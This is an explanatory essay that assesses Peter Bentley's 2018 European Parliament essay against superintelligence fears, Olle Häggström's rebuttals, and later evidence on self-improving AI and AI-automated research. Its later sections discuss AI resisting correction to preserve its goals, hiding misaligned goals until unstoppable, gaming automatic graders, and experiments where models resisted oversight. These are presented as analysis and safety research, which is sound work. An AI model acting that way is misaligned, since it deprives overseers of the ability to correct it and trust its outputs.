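# Peter Bentley's 2018 European Parliament essay on the "myths" of superintelligent AI, and how its claims have held up

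## The essay, its author and the debate in the European Parliament

"The Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence: Dispelling Common Myths" is a 2018 essay by Peter J. Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London. Bentley argues that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot escape human control and endanger humanity's survival, because intelligence of every kind grows slowly, with great effort, and one problem at a time. The essay appeared on 26 March 2018 in *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, a collection of four opinion pieces from STOA, the European Parliament's panel for assessing science and technology. STOA intended the collection as background reading for members of the Parliament (MEPs) and their staff, and left the authors responsible for their opinions.

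Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of three terms. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and another of the four authors, defines them in his contribution to the collection, which the Parliament also issued in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* by Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018). Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as reading number plates or playing chess. General AI handles the range of tasks that people do, and his examples run from chess and basketball to cooking, nursing and conversation at dinner. Superintelligence is an AI that clearly surpasses humans across the whole range of abilities we call intelligence. In 2018 nobody had built a general AI, let alone a superintelligent one.

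### From workshop to report

Bentley came to the subject as a builder of AI systems. According to Rise of AI's *Prof. Dr. Peter Bentley*, he took a degree in computer science and AI in 1993 and a doctorate on evolutionary computation applied to design in 1996, aged 24. In evolutionary computation, a program generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, keeps the best and varies those to make the next generation. He has also worked on artificial life (computer models of living things and how they evolve), on swarms, and on software modelled on the immune system. Autodesk's *Peter Bentley*, a profile from the design-software company where he is a visiting professor, credits him with more than 300 scientific papers and nine books, five of them popular science. The popular books include *Digital Biology* and *Digitized*. At the time of the essay he was also chief technology officer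 of an AI company, Braintree.

The invitation to Brussels came out of a parliamentary argument about robots. In February 2017 the Parliament adopted recommendations on civil-law rules for robotics, and María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal MEP, recalls that many members were hearing phrases such as "electronic personality" for perhaps the first time. She asked STOA to hold an event where experts would discuss whether optimism about AI was justified. The workshop took place on 19 October 2017, and *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017) is the Parliament's own account of it. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, opened with a lecture using long-run measures of human well-being to argue that humanity is making progress and has good reason to be hopeful in general. Four panellists then discussed AI specifically: Bentley, Häggström,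 the policy researcher Miles Brundage of the University of Oxford, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz.

Boucher and Lawrie summarise Bentley as arguing that AI is good at specific tasks but does not have, and never will have, the general intelligence it would need to seriously threaten humanity. He put it more strongly on the day, telling the audience that superintelligence was not going to emerge and that "it's entirely irrational to even conceive that it will emerge." Häggström transcribed the remark from the video and quoted it in his review of the report, *A spectacularly uneven AI report* (2018).

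Häggström (2017), in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, describes essentially a single argument for that certainty, drawn from the experience of people who develop AI. The argument was that progress takes hard work. A new algorithm solves one specific problem, improves quickly at first and then reaches diminishing returns, so somebody has to invent another algorithm for the next problem. Five months later, Bentley had expanded this argument into three laws.

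Pinker reached the same conclusion as Bentley for a different reason. Häggström separates the question of whether superintelligence will arrive from the question of whether it would do anything dangerous once it had. Bentley disputed that it would arrive, whereas Pinker disputed the danger because he thought it enough for engineers not to give machines destructive goals. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for either man than it looks, since a listener could accept one man's reason and reject the other's.

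### Real AI, fictional AI and the three laws

Bentley begins the essay by dividing AI into fact and fiction. Real AI, in his account, consists of hundreds of kinds of highly specialised software inside ordinary products, such as the voice recognition in Siri, the fraud detection that banks run in the background and the number-plate readers that police use. He compares these components to the gears and springs of a mechanical device. A broken gear may stop its machine, but it cannot turn into a killer robot, and he holds that embedded software likewise cannot turn into a malicious mind. Fictional AI is the general superintelligence that kills everyone, and he writes that researchers tend to work on real AI instead.

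The comparison accounts for a good deal of the essay's persuasiveness, and it fairly describes most commercial AI in 2018. It does not by itself show that engineers could never build anything else. To argue that, Bentley relies on his laws, each of which answers a myth. He presents them as a summary, simplified for lay readers, of what decades of AI research have found.

Bentley answers the myth that an AI able to modify itself will become superintelligent with the law that intelligence arises and grows only in response to challenges. He rejects the idea that enough simulated neurons, computers or memory will produce a mind greater than ours, arguing that intelligence depends on suitable structure and that adding resources is not enough. The last myth is that AI will grow exponentially cleverer because computer speed doubles every eighteen months. Bentley replies with the law that intelligence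 requires comprehensive testing, and argues that the effort this takes can grow exponentially and slow AI's progress.

After discussing the laws, Bentley turns to the history of his field, which he reads as a series of disappointments. In 1961 Claude Shannon, one of the founders of computer science, expected laboratories to produce something close to the robot of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. Forty years after that deadline, Bentley writes, engineers could barely make a robot walk. He describes a recurring cycle in which extraordinary claims bring publicity, publicity brings investment and new regulation, the technology falls short, funding disappears, and regulation stifles the remaining work. Researchers call the resulting slump an AI winter. Part of Bentley's worry about talk of superintelligence is that it will cause another one.

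Bentley does support regulating AI. He also worries that alarm about science fiction distracts legislators from software that already controls cars, and that people could die as a result. He asks for road-safety tests and certification for driverless cars, new driving tests for their owners, standard signals that show pedestrians when a car has detected them, and rules to stop personalised news feeds from polarising the public. Legislators can use these proposals more directly than the rest of the essay, and many of them would hold up even if the three laws failed.

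### Three other answers

Boucher, the STOA official responsible for the report, writes in an introduction that PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted that he gave the authors "carte blanche". Their essays differ enough that a reader can easily forget they answer the same question.

Brundage defends what he calls conditional optimism. He assumes that humanity solves the technical, ethical and political problems, including how to make powerful systems pursue the goals people intend, and asks how good the result could be. He does not predict that AI will turn out well. But if those problems are solved, he thinks the result could be very good, with faster science, better enforcement of agreements between states, and a society in which nobody has to do unwanted work.

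Häggström argues that superintelligence may arrive within decades, within centuries or never, and that this uncertainty is a reason to prepare. In his view, an AI with almost any final goal would have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both would help it reach that goal. People would therefore have to give it goals compatible with human values before it became powerful enough to resist correction.

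Metzinger mostly sets forecasting aside and makes recommendations to the European Union. The first is to develop a European charter on AI while working towards a global one. He wants the Union to ban research on autonomous offensive weapons. He would also ban research that risks creating conscious machines, because such machines might suffer.

Bentley is thus alone among the four in treating superintelligence as something that policy can safely ignore.

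### Praise and a hostile review

Giménez Barbat, who wrote the foreword, sided with Bentley. She warns legislators against the temptation to regulate problems that do not exist, and attributes extravagant fears of a hostile superintelligence to an ancestral human tendency toward pessimism. She cites Bentley's view that the existential threat from AI is among the most widespread myths, and describes the idea of robots that want to dominate the world as pure science fiction. The foreword in the Spanish edition takes only an estimate of AI's economic value from Häggström's essay and leaves out his argument about catastrophic risk. It gives the estimate as 30 billion dollars, while the figure in the essay is 50 trillion.

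Pinker praised the whole report as a "superb collection, from real experts" (Boucher, 2018, *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*). On Twitter he especially recommended Bentley's essay and added that he had made similar arguments in his own book *Enlightenment Now*.

In his review of 30 March 2018, Häggström judged the essays by Brundage and Metzinger to be of very high quality, declined to grade his own, and called Bentley's "abysmally bad". Several of his seven objections concern the laws themselves. He thinks Bentley misuses a mathematical theorem, attacks a position on computing power that no serious thinker holds, and demands a standard of testing that no engineering project meets. Häggström was an interested party, having argued the opposite case on the same panel and in the same collection, but his objections are specific enough to check against the essay.

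### Do the builders know best?

Bentley complains at the start of his essay that the public debate seldom includes "the people who understand AI the most", meaning the computer scientists and engineers who build and test it. He offers the essay as a correction. The claim deserves scrutiny because much of his case consists of reports about what AI researchers know from experience, which a lay reader has little choice but to trust.

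Häggström objects that expertise in developing AI does not necessarily make someone an expert in forecasting it, and observes that hardly anyone credits farmers with special insight into the future of agriculture. The analogy slightly understates what practitioners know. Farmers know which crops fail in which soils, and AI developers know where current methods break down, which helps them predict what is likely to happen next year. This knowledge is much less useful for predicting what somebody else may invent in thirty years, and the claim Bentley made in Brussels had no time limit.

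Häggström also objects, more simply and more damagingly, that prominent builders of AI disagree with Bentley. If builders are divided, an appeal to their authority cannot settle the matter. Häggström names Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, both of whom take catastrophic scenarios seriously. Russell later wrote a book about how humans could keep control of machines more powerful than themselves. Brundage opens *Scaling Up Humanity*, his essay in the same collection, by noting that expert opinion on the timing of future AI varies widely, and Bentley himself cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers that also suggests this.

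In his report on the workshop, Häggström borrows a point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. Developers who struggle daily to get anything working tend to infer that general AI must be far away. But they would presumably struggle in much the same way five years or one year before a breakthrough, so their difficulties are poor evidence of how far away it is.

Bentley writes in a footnote that researchers do not know why some of their best methods work or how to improve them, and elsewhere that no mathematics can predict the abilities of a new AI design. He uses both points to argue that progress must be slow. But they also make his case harder to defend, because researchers who cannot predict what their next design will do are not well placed to rule out what later designs might do. Häggström makes a related complaint about the essay's conclusion, where Bentley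 declares that "we are terrible at predicting the future" and seems to exempt his own prediction.

Bentley's experience is still useful. A developer's testimony is good evidence about the methods he has used, on questions such as how much testing a driverless car needs or how hard it is to add a new ability to a system without breaking the old ones. Bentley's methods were chiefly biological, and he says that he draws his law about challenges from research on artificial life. Whether a lesson from evolving small digital organisms applies to other ways of building AI is an empirical question. Boucher is more modest than Bentley on this point, writing in the report's introduction that "No discipline has a monopoly on wisdom", though engineers have an important part in judging what is technically possible.

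### What Bentley has written since

Bentley has gone on explaining AI to the public. In 2020 he published *10 Short Lessons in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, and in June 2024, after large language models such as ChatGPT had become widely familiar, *Artificial Intelligence in Byte-sized Chunks* (2024). (A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems.)

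The publisher's advertisement for *Artificial Intelligence in Byte-sized Chunks* says that AI looks set to transform technology "in both good and bad ways", and names fake images and false information as harms that AI could do in the wrong hands. This is more worried than the 2018 essay's closing advice not to fear AI, but the worry is about misuse by people, and Bentley had already asked in 2018 for rules on polarising news feeds. The publisher also describes Bentley's book as leading up to AIs that "have more neurons than the human brain", the kind of comparison by neuron count that he had called a myth. Publishers' copy is weak evidence of an author's opinions, however.

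It is unclear whether Bentley has revised his view of superintelligence, because these descriptions contain neither a retraction nor a restatement of the three laws or the statement he made in Brussels. His opponent, Häggström, has been more explicit. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, Häggström (2024) looked back to the 2017 meeting and wrote that the world now seemed "closer than ever" to that brink.

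### Claims that time can test

Several of Bentley's 2018 claims can be checked. He wrote that AI can develop only slowly, through small improvements that specialists make by posing a harder challenge, designing a new structure for it and testing the result. He gave no rate, so what counts as slow is debatable, but his description can at least be compared with how AI has developed since.

Bentley was more exact about the narrowness of AI. He wrote that no single AI on the planet could use the same method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, control a robot running down a crowded street, wash dishes in a sink and plan an investment strategy. He expected this to last because, he argued, each kind of problem needs its own structure. His account of hype also implies that investors would lose patience after the excitement of the 2010s and that another AI winter would follow.

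The arrival of superintelligence would refute Bentley's prediction that it will never emerge, but no number of years without it can confirm the prediction, because Häggström could always answer that it may still come. Such years would not refute Häggström's own position either, which is that superintelligence might come in decades, in centuries or not at all. But the course of AI research can test Bentley's premises. He inferred "never" from a picture of that research in which every advance is slow, narrow and separately engineered. If research no longer fits that picture, his inference loses its support, even though his conclusion remains unrefuted.

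## First claim: an AI cannot improve itself out of control

Bentley's first law is that intelligence grows only in response to challenges. He concludes from it that no AI will ever undergo runaway self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at improving AI, so that its abilities grow faster than people can control. Other writers call this process an intelligence explosion or a singularity.

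### The number-plate reader

Bentley begins by arguing that brains are extraordinarily hard to evolve and that organisms can meet most of nature's challenges without one, so few species have a brain and fewer still have a complex one. In his view, intelligence is worth having only when challenges are urgent, varied and hard to predict, and it develops only when the organism's future depends on meeting them. He thinks the same holds for software. A developer writes an algorithm for one challenge, and to make the AI more general, the developer has to set harder and more varied challenges, devise new algorithms for them and keep the ones that succeed.

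Bentley's example is a police number-plate reader. Even if an engineer let it alter its own code, its only task would still be reading number plates, so learning to plan or converse would not help it. Bentley therefore expects that it would never become more intelligent. He infers that an AI will become only as intelligent as people encourage or force it to be.

The example is sound, but the inference adds a role for people that isn't in the premise. Nobody set the challenges that produced the human brain. Many of them came from other organisms, as when predators became faster and their prey became better at escaping in response, and vice versa. If a computer program can generate challenges in a similar way and score the answers, an AI could keep improving without human involvement, and the first law would still be true.

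### What Rice's theorem rules out

Bentley makes a second argument against self-modification in a box on mathematics under his next myth. It rests on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what a program does (as opposed to how its code is written) that some programs have and others lack, such as giving the right answer to every input. Rice proved that, for any such property, no algorithm can examine every possible program and always report correctly whether it has the property.

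The proof shows that such an algorithm could also solve a problem known to be unsolvable. For any program P, it is possible to write a second program that runs P and then, if P finishes, computes the right answers. This second program is correct exactly when P finishes, so an algorithm that always recognised correct programs could always tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for every program.

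Bentley overstates the theorem when he takes it to mean that an AI can never know, without empirical tests, whether a change to itself works in all cases. Rice showed that no single method succeeds on every program, but proofs about particular programs are still possible. Programmers have proved that some compilers and operating-system kernels meet their specifications. An AI could accept only the changes it managed to prove beneficial. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system, the Gödel machine, in 2003, but according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version remained out of reach for years.

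Tests do not get around the theorem either, because a finite number of tests leaves most inputs untried. Human programmers face the same limit and seldom prove their changes correct, but they have improved AI a great deal by trying things and keeping what works. So Bentley can conclude from Rice's theorem at most that a self-improving AI would usually have to work by trial and error, as its designers do.

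### Challenges that nobody sets

A clear example of automatic challenges was already public when Bentley wrote. On 18 October 2017, the day before the Brussels workshop, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It was given the rules and began by playing random moves. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search then looked ahead from those suggestions and usually found better moves. Training adjusted the network towards the moves the search had selected and towards the results of the games. Since the opponent was the program's own best version so far, it grew stronger whenever the program did. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

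In December 2017 DeepMind followed it with AlphaZero, which used one method to learn chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Within twenty-four hours of training it was playing each game at a superhuman level.

Self-play fits the first law closely, because each gain came from a harder challenge and a reward for meeting it. But nobody had to devise the next challenge. People did choose the games and write the learning method, and AlphaZero never learned to do anything but play board games, so Bentley could fairly reply that it posed no danger. Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, also sees little reason to worry about AlphaZero, because games of this kind are unlikely to be the most significant part of intelligence. But he argues that runaway self-improvement may not require general AI, since an AI could lack many human abilities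 and still be good at constructing AI.

That makes programming and mathematics more important than Go, and in both a computer can often check the answer. Since 2024, when OpenAI released its model o1, laboratories have used such checks to train "reasoning models", large language models that work through a problem at length before answering. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training then makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody needs to mark the work or show the model how to reach each answer.

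Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began improving 90% faster in April 2024, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. Laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly that time, which may have contributed to the increase. The timing matches only loosely, since the reasoning model o1 came out five months later, and it cannot show how much of the increase the method caused. People still choose most of the problems. But the developer Bentley described, who devises a new algorithm for each challenge, has largely disappeared from this part of the work, because one training method works for thousands of different problems.

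### A program that rewrites itself

Unlike these systems, the one Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built in *Darwin Gödel Machine* edits its own code. It comes close to the case Bentley imagined, in which the number-plate reader could change itself. They kept Schmidhuber's idea of an AI that rewrites itself. He required proof that each change was beneficial, which they say is impossible in practice for most changes, so their system tests each change instead.

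The system starts with a single coding agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) inside a short program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies logs of its performance on programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. This creates a new agent, which first attempts ten tasks. If the new agent can no longer edit code, the system throws it away. Otherwise it joins the archive, and the more promising agents go on to larger sets of tasks.

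The archive also keeps mediocre agents. The system is more likely to pick parents that score well and have few offspring, but it can pick any agent, because a change that looks useless now may make a later one possible. In one run, the best agent's lineage included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible but ordinary. One let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace specific text, whereas the original tool displayed or overwrote the whole file. Another made the agent try a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt.

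Two further results bear on whether the system was improving its ability to improve. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications without receiving any of the upgrades, and progress soon tapered off. The gains also held when both agents ran on a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%, so the system had not merely tuned itself to the quirks of one model.

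Bentley was right about testing, and Zhang and colleagues rely on the same premise. His conclusion has held up less well. People supplied the tasks and the scoring, but the system improved without people designing the improvements or deciding which to keep.

The experiment was also far from runaway self-improvement. The language model stayed frozen throughout, so the system rewrote only the tools around it. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were fixed too. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, cost a good deal of money, and produced an agent about as good as the best openly available hand-built one. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

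Other researchers have since relaxed some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how productive whole family lines of agents are. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* cites a system called Hyperagents in which the improvement procedure can itself be modified.

All of this descends from evolutionary computation, Bentley's own field, and so does AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. In AlphaEvolve, Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the better programs become the starting point for the next round. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best known method, which dated from 1969. It also sped up a calculation used in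 training Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. The saving is small, but it is an actual instance of an AI improving the process that makes it.

### How much of AI research AI now does

The laboratories' own figures suggest that AI does a large share of the routine work of building AI. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code. In September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal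 platform in August.

Such figures are easy to overinterpret. According to a guess in a 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because much of the extra code would have little value.

A better measure is whether research goes faster. METR, an independent evaluator, spent August to October 2026 examining this inside Anthropic. By Globaia's account, METR estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October. Most of that came from AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

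The human contribution that matters most to Bentley's argument is judgement about what to try next and what to conclude from the result. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this judgement in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. They gave 24 human experts the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one high-end chip, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

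The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, though the 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, judged without regard to computing time, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

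Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had any new ideas. Of 540 solutions that models submitted, none contained a component that was new to the research literature. Neither did any of the human experts' solutions, so the result reflects the short, well-defined problems as much as the machines. People had chosen every problem, and the models were normally told how their solutions would be scored. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried roughly halved, although with so few problems the drop could be chance.

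OpenAI similarly says that its "automated research intern", which it had promised by September 2026, carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company wants a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about an AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement.

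AI is already accelerating AI research under human direction. The loops that have run without people, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are small and operate within limits that people set beforehand. Nobody has observed a loop in which an AI chooses the research, trains a better successor and leaves that successor to continue.

How far away such a loop is depends partly on what the remaining people contribute. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurements into an economic model of AI research. In a laboratory where AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers, progress in algorithms would sustain itself under most of the model's plausible assumptions. If a third of the spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. They present the result as naive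 extrapolation, and it assumes that skill on small problems carries over to the largest laboratories. Still, it suggests that going from mostly to fully automated research could matter more than the steps before it.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the dangers of accelerating AI progress and called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Pachocki is the kind of builder Bentley wanted the public to hear, though his concern does not prove that AI will improve itself out of control.

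There are better reasons than the first law for doubting that a closed loop would run out of control. In January 2018, two months before Bentley's essay, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argued that designing better machines may yield diminishing returns, as extra computing power does in chess. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* also sets out his point about bottlenecks: a process can go no faster than its slowest part, so a single step that AI cannot speed up might halt an intelligence explosion. These arguments are compatible with AI setting its own challenges and improving itself for a while. How long the gains would continue is a question about rates, which evidence such as METR's can begin to answer.

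### Would a superintelligence harm us?

Even if someone did create a superintelligence, Bentley sees "no evidence" that it would want to harm people. He suspects that people who fear it are projecting human violence onto machines that do not have human minds. He expects AI to evolve alongside people, who will shape it to their needs as they have shaped crops, livestock and pets. He points out that cats and dogs are not plotting to kill everyone, and he thinks a more advanced AI would fit so closely into human society that it would no more want to kill us than to kill itself.

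Häggström was angrier about this passage than about almost any other. He had explained in Brussels, with Bentley on the panel, why an AI might do harm without any violent urge, and Bentley's essay cites Häggström's book on the subject. Häggström called it "deeply dishonest" to declare that no such reason existed without responding to his explanation.

That reason has two parts. First, an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, because intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not determine what those goals are. Second, almost any final goal gives an AI reason to pursue what Häggström calls instrumental goals, such as surviving and gathering resources.

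It would also have reason to keep its goal. In his chapter of the collection, Häggström gives the stock example of an AI whose only aim is to make paper clips. If it considered adopting a worthier aim, such as protecting ecosystems, it would have to judge the change by its current aim, and the change would mean fewer paper clips. An AI whose goals clashed with people's might hide them until nobody could stop it. None of this requires malice, so Bentley's remark about human violence does not answer the argument.

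Omohundro and Bostrom's predictions are indeed more confident than the foundations of their theory justify. Häggström conceded this a year later in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, where he called the theory tentative and in need of more rigorous foundations, but found the criticisms of it "far from conclusive". The argument assumes an AI that pursues a stable goal and plans far ahead. Only experiments can settle whether training produces such an AI.

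Bentley's comparison with pets is also incomplete. As Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out, dogs are safe largely because breeders ruthlessly selected against aggression. Breeders who wanted aggression towards other animals got that too, but breeders can select only for behaviour they see. The article calls an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it escapes and regains its autonomy. The comparison is therefore reassuring only while people decide which AIs to keep and copy, and Häggström worries about an AI capable enough to take that decision away from them.

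Developers who train language models face the same limit. If reinforcement learning rewards a model whenever an automatic grader approves its answer, and the grader sometimes approves bad answers, the model could learn to give answers that the grader approves but that serve users badly. The first law would still hold, since the model would become what training rewarded, but the reward would not match what people wanted.

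A model that preferred to please a grader would still be far from planning to seize resources. Models have resisted human oversight in some experiments, but in ordinary use they largely cooperate with people, and developers train them to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Jaffe and Sherburn ran research contests in which cheating could have helped the models, yet their audit found none in the newest models' final submissions. They attribute this partly to careful wording of the instructions and design of the tasks.

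Bentley expected people to shape AI to suit themselves, which describes most present models fairly well. Shaping them has taken continual work, though, and developers can still inspect, retrain and withdraw them. Their success so far is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence that could prevent its developers from doing so.

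## Second claim: more computing power does not produce general intelligence

Bentley's second law is that intelligence depends on suitable structure. He is responding to unnamed commentators who think an AI with a trillion simulated neurons must be cleverer than a person, whose brain has a hundred billion. He replies that the arrangement of the neurons matters more than their number. He says that seeing, moving muscles and storing memories each need a different neural structure, and that a small number of neurons can do astonishingly clever things in the right arrangement.

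Under the law, a new kind of problem may need a structure that nobody has invented yet. Engineers then have to fit that structure into the existing system without disturbing the abilities already there, which Bentley calls extremely difficult. He expects intelligence to accumulate in layers, as it did in the brain, and sees no reason for it to surge with more computing power.

The law is hard to dispute in its plain form, since a trillion neurons wired together at random would do nothing useful. But Bentley also claims that no single structure can work for many kinds of problem, and this stronger claim makes general AI look remote. He supports it with a mathematical theorem and a list of six tasks.

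### The No Free Lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the theorem for machine learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published a version for search problems a year later. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that all algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems, meaning that every logically possible problem counts the same.

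Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate this in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* with an example about breakfast. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings, and each bowl is either tasty or not, which gives eight possible sequences. Suppose the first two bowls were tasty. Two sequences are still possible, one with a tasty third bowl and one without. A learner that expects the third bowl to be like the first two is right in the first case, and a learner that expects a change is right in the second. The same holds whatever the first two bowls were like, so every learner predicts the third bowl correctly in exactly half of the eight sequences.

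The result is just as even if the learner has to guess on all three mornings. There are 128 possible learners, one for each rule that turns past bowls into guesses. Of the eight possible sequences, each learner makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three sequences, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

Bentley infers that no structure suits all problems and that engineers therefore need a new algorithm for each new problem, at least if they want the most effective intelligence. The premise is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. An algorithm could be good at every problem people care about, with the offsetting failures falling on problems that nobody will ever meet.

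Almost all logically possible problems are of that useless kind. In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), Häggström points out that choosing a problem at random from all possible ones is equivalent to rolling a die separately for every answer in it. The answers a learner has seen then carry no information about the ones it hasn't, so every method does equally badly. He was writing against William Dembski, who had used the theorem to argue that natural selection could not have produced complex organisms. In his 2018 review, Häggström accused Bentley of using the same trick to argue against superintelligence. He called the theorem "an utter triviality" that does not apply to a world with structure, such as ours.

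That dismissal is a little hasty. Wolpert agrees that the theorem is not an argument for assuming a uniform distribution, but he warns that showing the real distribution to be uneven does not by itself establish which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well to the extent that it matches the problems it is given. So anyone who believes in general learners still has to explain what real problems have in common and show that one learner can exploit it.

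Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, try to do both. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin tosses will almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of tosses. Nearly all possible data resemble the coin tosses. A random string has less than a one in 500,000 chance of being the output of a program at least twenty bits shorter than the string. Real data are very different, and Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of many real datasets to well below the size that random labels would need.

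They then looked for a matching preference in neural networks. They used networks designed for photographs on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays, turning each entry into a pixel. The design did not suit the task, because neighbouring pixels were unrelated, but the networks still predicted well. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that came from simple formulas. Its predecessor GPT-2 favoured simple sequences even before training, when its settings were still random.

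Another argument by Goldblum and colleagues is awkward for Bentley. An engineer who inspects a problem and picks an algorithm for it forms, together with that algorithm, a single learning procedure, so the theorem applies to them too. If it ruled out general learners, it would also rule out AI engineers. Goldblum and colleagues also calculate that a computer could pick the algorithm instead. If it chose among 100 million candidate models by testing them on 20,000 examples, the chosen model's measured error would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on new data.

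Part of the second law still holds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorem's valid lesson is that anything that learns from data alone must have a bias, meaning that it favours some patterns over others before it sees any evidence. A preference for simplicity is one such bias. Lattimore and Hutter's *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some algorithms beat others once simpler problems count for more, although a computer can only approximate the best algorithms in their theory. So a learner needs suitable structure, but the theorem doesn't show how many problems one structure can handle.

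Bentley argued at the Brussels workshop that each algorithm solves one problem. Häggström later responded that the human brain suggests the number is large. Bentley's essay includes a reply of sorts, that the brain combines many specialised structures, each suited to part of a task. That is a fair description of the brain, but people also learn driving and company finance, which are too recent for specialised structures to have evolved for them.

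### From the transformer to general-purpose models

A structure with very wide uses already existed when Bentley wrote. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network designed mainly for translation. For each word in a passage, the network computes how relevant every other word is and mixes in information from those words accordingly. Most earlier language networks worked through a text one word at a time, but a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Engineers can also cut a picture into patches or a recording into short slices and feed them in the same way.

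In January 2020 a team at OpenAI reported that a transformer's prediction errors fell smoothly as the team increased the model's size, the amount of training text and the computing power used in training. Researchers now call these relationships scaling laws. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, made little difference by comparison. A few months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Given a few examples in its instructions, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic without further training.

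In 2018 Häggström called the idea Bentley was attacking, that computing power would create superintelligence, a "silly straw man". He wrote that no serious thinker, "not even Ray Kurzweil", thought computing power would be enough on its own. The idea looked much less like a straw man by 2021, when Häggström himself pointed out that GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2 through "brute-force upscaling" alone. He thought it legitimate to ask whether still larger language models might give AI more control over the world than humans have. His two positions are consistent, because GPT-3 also needed the transformer and an enormous quantity of text.

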